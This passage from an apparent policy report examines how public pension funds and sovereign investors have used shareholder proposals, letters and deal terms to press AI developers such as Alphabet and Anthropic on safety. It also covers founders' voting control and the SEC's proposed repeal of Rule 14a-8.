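Timing explains part of the gap on catastrophic risk. SpaceX and Anthropic listed too late for the 2026 season, and OpenAI is still private. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a listing "ill-advised" in September (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). But Alphabet and Meta also build advanced models and have held annual meetings for years, so anyone who wanted a vote on catastrophic risk could have sought one there.

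### American public funds

Public funds rarely write AI proposals and mostly vote on those filed by others. No state investor was the lead filer of any of the ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet. Faith-based, labour-linked and values-based investors filed six, and conservative advocacy groups filed the other four.

Public funds could do more. Patterson and colleagues list the New York State Common Retirement Fund among the sponsors of the year's best-supported social proposals, particularly those on political spending and lobbying, several of which won between 40% and 50% of the vote. That is far more than any AI proposal received, and it shows that a public fund can put a subject of its choosing to a shareholder vote and attract mainstream investors.

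Some funds have also begun adding AI to their policies. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) collects examples from "first-mover" asset owners and managers, including their voting rules on AI, what they expect of companies, and their engagements. Vermont and Connecticut don't strictly need new rules, because their voting guidelines already cover systemic risk. A fund with such a policy could vote against a director at a careless AI developer without waiting for a shareholder proposal.

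The clearest action on safety by an American public fund was a letter sent outside any annual meeting. In October 2026 Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, wrote to ask Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to delay the company's stock market listing. Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) reports that Levine cited growing concerns about safety and security. Amodei had himself called for the whole industry to slow development of its most advanced models.

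Anthropic listed five weeks later. Levine had no vote, and it isn't obvious that a delay would have made the company's models safer. A delay would have held back money that Anthropic could spend on training larger models, but it would also have postponed the regular disclosures that listed companies must make. The request also conflicted with other public funds' financial interests. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the largest American public plans stood to gain from the listing.

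SOC Investment Group also pressed for a delay. On 21 October it wrote to three of the banks selling the shares, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, and in November it urged prospective investors to be cautious. Its campaign concerned the company's operations and governance, which are safer reasons for a pension trustee to hesitate than concerns about humanity's future.

### The reasons funds give

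The written arguments are mostly about company value. In support of the audit committee proposal, SHARE cited a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations without consent. According to the proposal's text, as recorded in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, good oversight would reduce later costs from lawsuits and regulators. But Alphabet made a profit of $132 billion in 2025. At that rate it earns $68 million in less than five hours, so the settlement is a weak argument from company value unless it is an early sign of much bigger claims.

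Investors often present moral concerns as financial ones. Azzad Asset Management, a Muslim faith-based firm, joined the campaign over government use of Google's technology. Its spokesman told Beatrice Nolan that many students had pledged not to work for Alphabet while it aided possible human rights violations, and that the company could lose talent as a result. That may be true, but it seems unlikely to be the main reason a faith-based investor objects to such violations.

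NBIM's standard text is more ambiguous. In it, NBIM asks boards to account for material risks to the company and for "the broader environmental and social consequences of its operations and products". The second part covers harm to outsiders, but NBIM doesn't explain whether that harm matters because it damages the rest of the portfolio or because it is wrong. NBIM then returns to what the fund needs "as a financial investor". Portfolio value is explicit in the 2023 paper but hardly appears in the reasons for particular votes.

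Under the same text, NBIM won't support a proposal that appears to "impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods". This condition could decide the test case. A demand that outsiders test every major model before release could easily be seen as prescriptive, so the fund might vote no even though its own paper favours independent verification. The fund would be more likely to support a request for a report on how the company tests its models and who checks the results. Such a request would protect people less, because a company can publish an honest report about inadequate tests.

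### Why the votes change so little

Founders' special shares are the most visible obstacle. At the companies' 2026 meetings, founders held 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, according to Glass Lewis. Palantir's three founders control its board permanently. Such shares reduce NBIM's voting power at SpaceX, where it has 0.05% of the shares but 0.01% of the votes. At Nvidia, it has 1.28% of both.

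A proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote won 31.1% overall and up to 95.9% outside Class B, with NBIM's support. The founders' votes alone defeated it, but Alphabet's AI proposals would have failed even without those votes, since the most popular one had at most 37.6% support outside Class B. At Amazon, which has no shares with extra votes, the most popular AI proposal won 18.4%. It asked for a report on how AI and data centres affect the company's climate goals.

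Support is also falling. AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won an average of 21.4% of votes in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. If so, a well-drafted safety proposal might beat this very low average.

Founders' votes can also keep a subject off later ballots. Under current federal rules, a company may leave out a proposal if a similar one won less than 5% of the vote the first time. The audit committee proposal at Alphabet won 3.7%, so the company could leave out a similar one, although up to 11.5% of votes outside Class B supported the original.

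Most shareholder proposals are only advisory, but they can still spread a practice. James McRitchie, the shareholder who lost the Delaware case against Meta's directors, gives the example of proxy access, which lets shareholders put their own board candidates on the company's ballot. In *Lobby Day*, a set of arguments for lobbying Congress, McRitchie (2026) writes that the number of companies offering it rose from 6 to about 800. Most investors wanted this right, so its spread offers limited encouragement for AI safety proposals with single-digit support.

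According to the analysis of Alphabet's meeting, the audit committee proposal led the company to act before the vote by creating a new risk committee. That is doubtful, because SHARE's complaint was about changes made in October 2025, the same month the board set up the committee. Those changes may have prompted the proposal.

### The plan to end the federal proposal rule

American shareholders may soon lose the federal right to put proposals on the ballot. Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a listed company to include qualifying shareholder proposals in its voting papers. On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the rule and leave the matter to state law and companies' governing documents. The SEC argues in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule exceeds its legal authority and has held back the development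 of state law.

A second change would affect proposals that investors raise at the meeting. If someone presents the testing proposal there and the developer has left it off its voting card, the company often can't now vote against it on behalf of shareholders who returned the card. Under the amendment it could, except for shareholders who had ticked a box to withhold that power, and many small shareholders would presumably miss the box.

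The rule is still in force. Comments on the proposed repeal closed on 20 November, and McRitchie writes that the SEC could take its final vote before the 2027 meetings. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports that experts think a lawsuit could pause the repeal, and also reports fears of a "race to bottom", in which states would compete to offer companies the weakest shareholder rights.

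The SEC estimates the savings from repeal at about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal. McRitchie objects that the SEC gives no dollar value to any benefit. He is a campaigner with an obvious interest, but the objection is fair, since counting only costs will always favour repeal. $49,000 is also a trivial amount for a developer worth $1.5 trillion to spend on learning what shareholders think about testing.

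SEC staff have already largely stopped answering companies that ask whether they can leave out a shareholder proposal, a change that took effect in November 2025. In 2025, before the change, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed on only five, and four of the twelve reached a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. Other companies were more cautious, and at least one lost in court after leaving a proposal out. Patterson and colleagues cite estimates that shareholders submitted 40% to 50% fewer proposals in 2026 than in 2025.

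State funds in Florida, Wisconsin and Connecticut warned of disruption the day before the SEC published its plan, according to *US state pension funds warn of proposal disruptions after SEC move* (Webb, 2026). Florida's inclusion suggests that the concern isn't limited to funds that favour social causes.

A big public fund could probably cope with the repeal better than the church pension plans and small investment firms that file most AI proposals. It can get a meeting with a board, vote against directors or pay to contact other shareholders. But if the small filers stop filing, state funds will have far fewer AI proposals to vote on, and those that want one about safety may have to draft and defend it themselves.

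### Stakes in private developers

An investor in a private company has whatever rights it can negotiate. In a typical venture deal, investors buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders are paid if someone buys the company. They usually receive regular financial statements and may invest in later rounds to keep their percentage stake. As a group they can often veto a few decisions, such as the creation of shares that rank above their own, and the lead investor may get a seat on the board or send an observer. These rights protect the investment but don't normally give investors a say over when the company releases a model.

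A state investor could ask for more in a side letter, a private agreement between the company and one investor. The letter might require the company to report serious safety incidents promptly, for example, or to share the results of outside tests. GIC, which co-led two of Anthropic's funding rounds, was well placed to ask for such terms, and so was CPP Investments, apparently a lender to xAI.

No state investor appears to have published a safety condition of this kind. Some may have agreed to one privately, since side letters are usually confidential. But a secret condition doesn't reassure the people whose money is at stake or put pressure on rival developers to accept the same terms.

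Most negotiated rights also end when a company lists, because preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones. Anthropic's earlier backers now presumably depend on their votes, which the founders can outweigh on most matters. The company also faces new financial pressure. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years as a listed company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

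To mark Anthropic's listing, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Sharma (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the prospectus shows who can pause a release, and that investors should find out whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. A state fund could ask the board this privately, whatever happens to the SEC's rule.

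No state investor is publicly known to have refused or sold a stake in an AI developer on safety grounds. The nearest examples come from Denmark, where several pension companies declined to buy SpaceX shares at the June listing. Velliv, which is not a state investor, excluded the company altogether. B.T.'s *Flere danske pensionsselskaber holder fingrene fra SpaceX* (2026) quotes Velliv's head of sustainable investment on the share price and the tight limits on shareholders' influence, with no mention of what xAI's models might do. Funds seldom explain why they turn down private deals, so a state investor could have refused one over safety without the public knowing.
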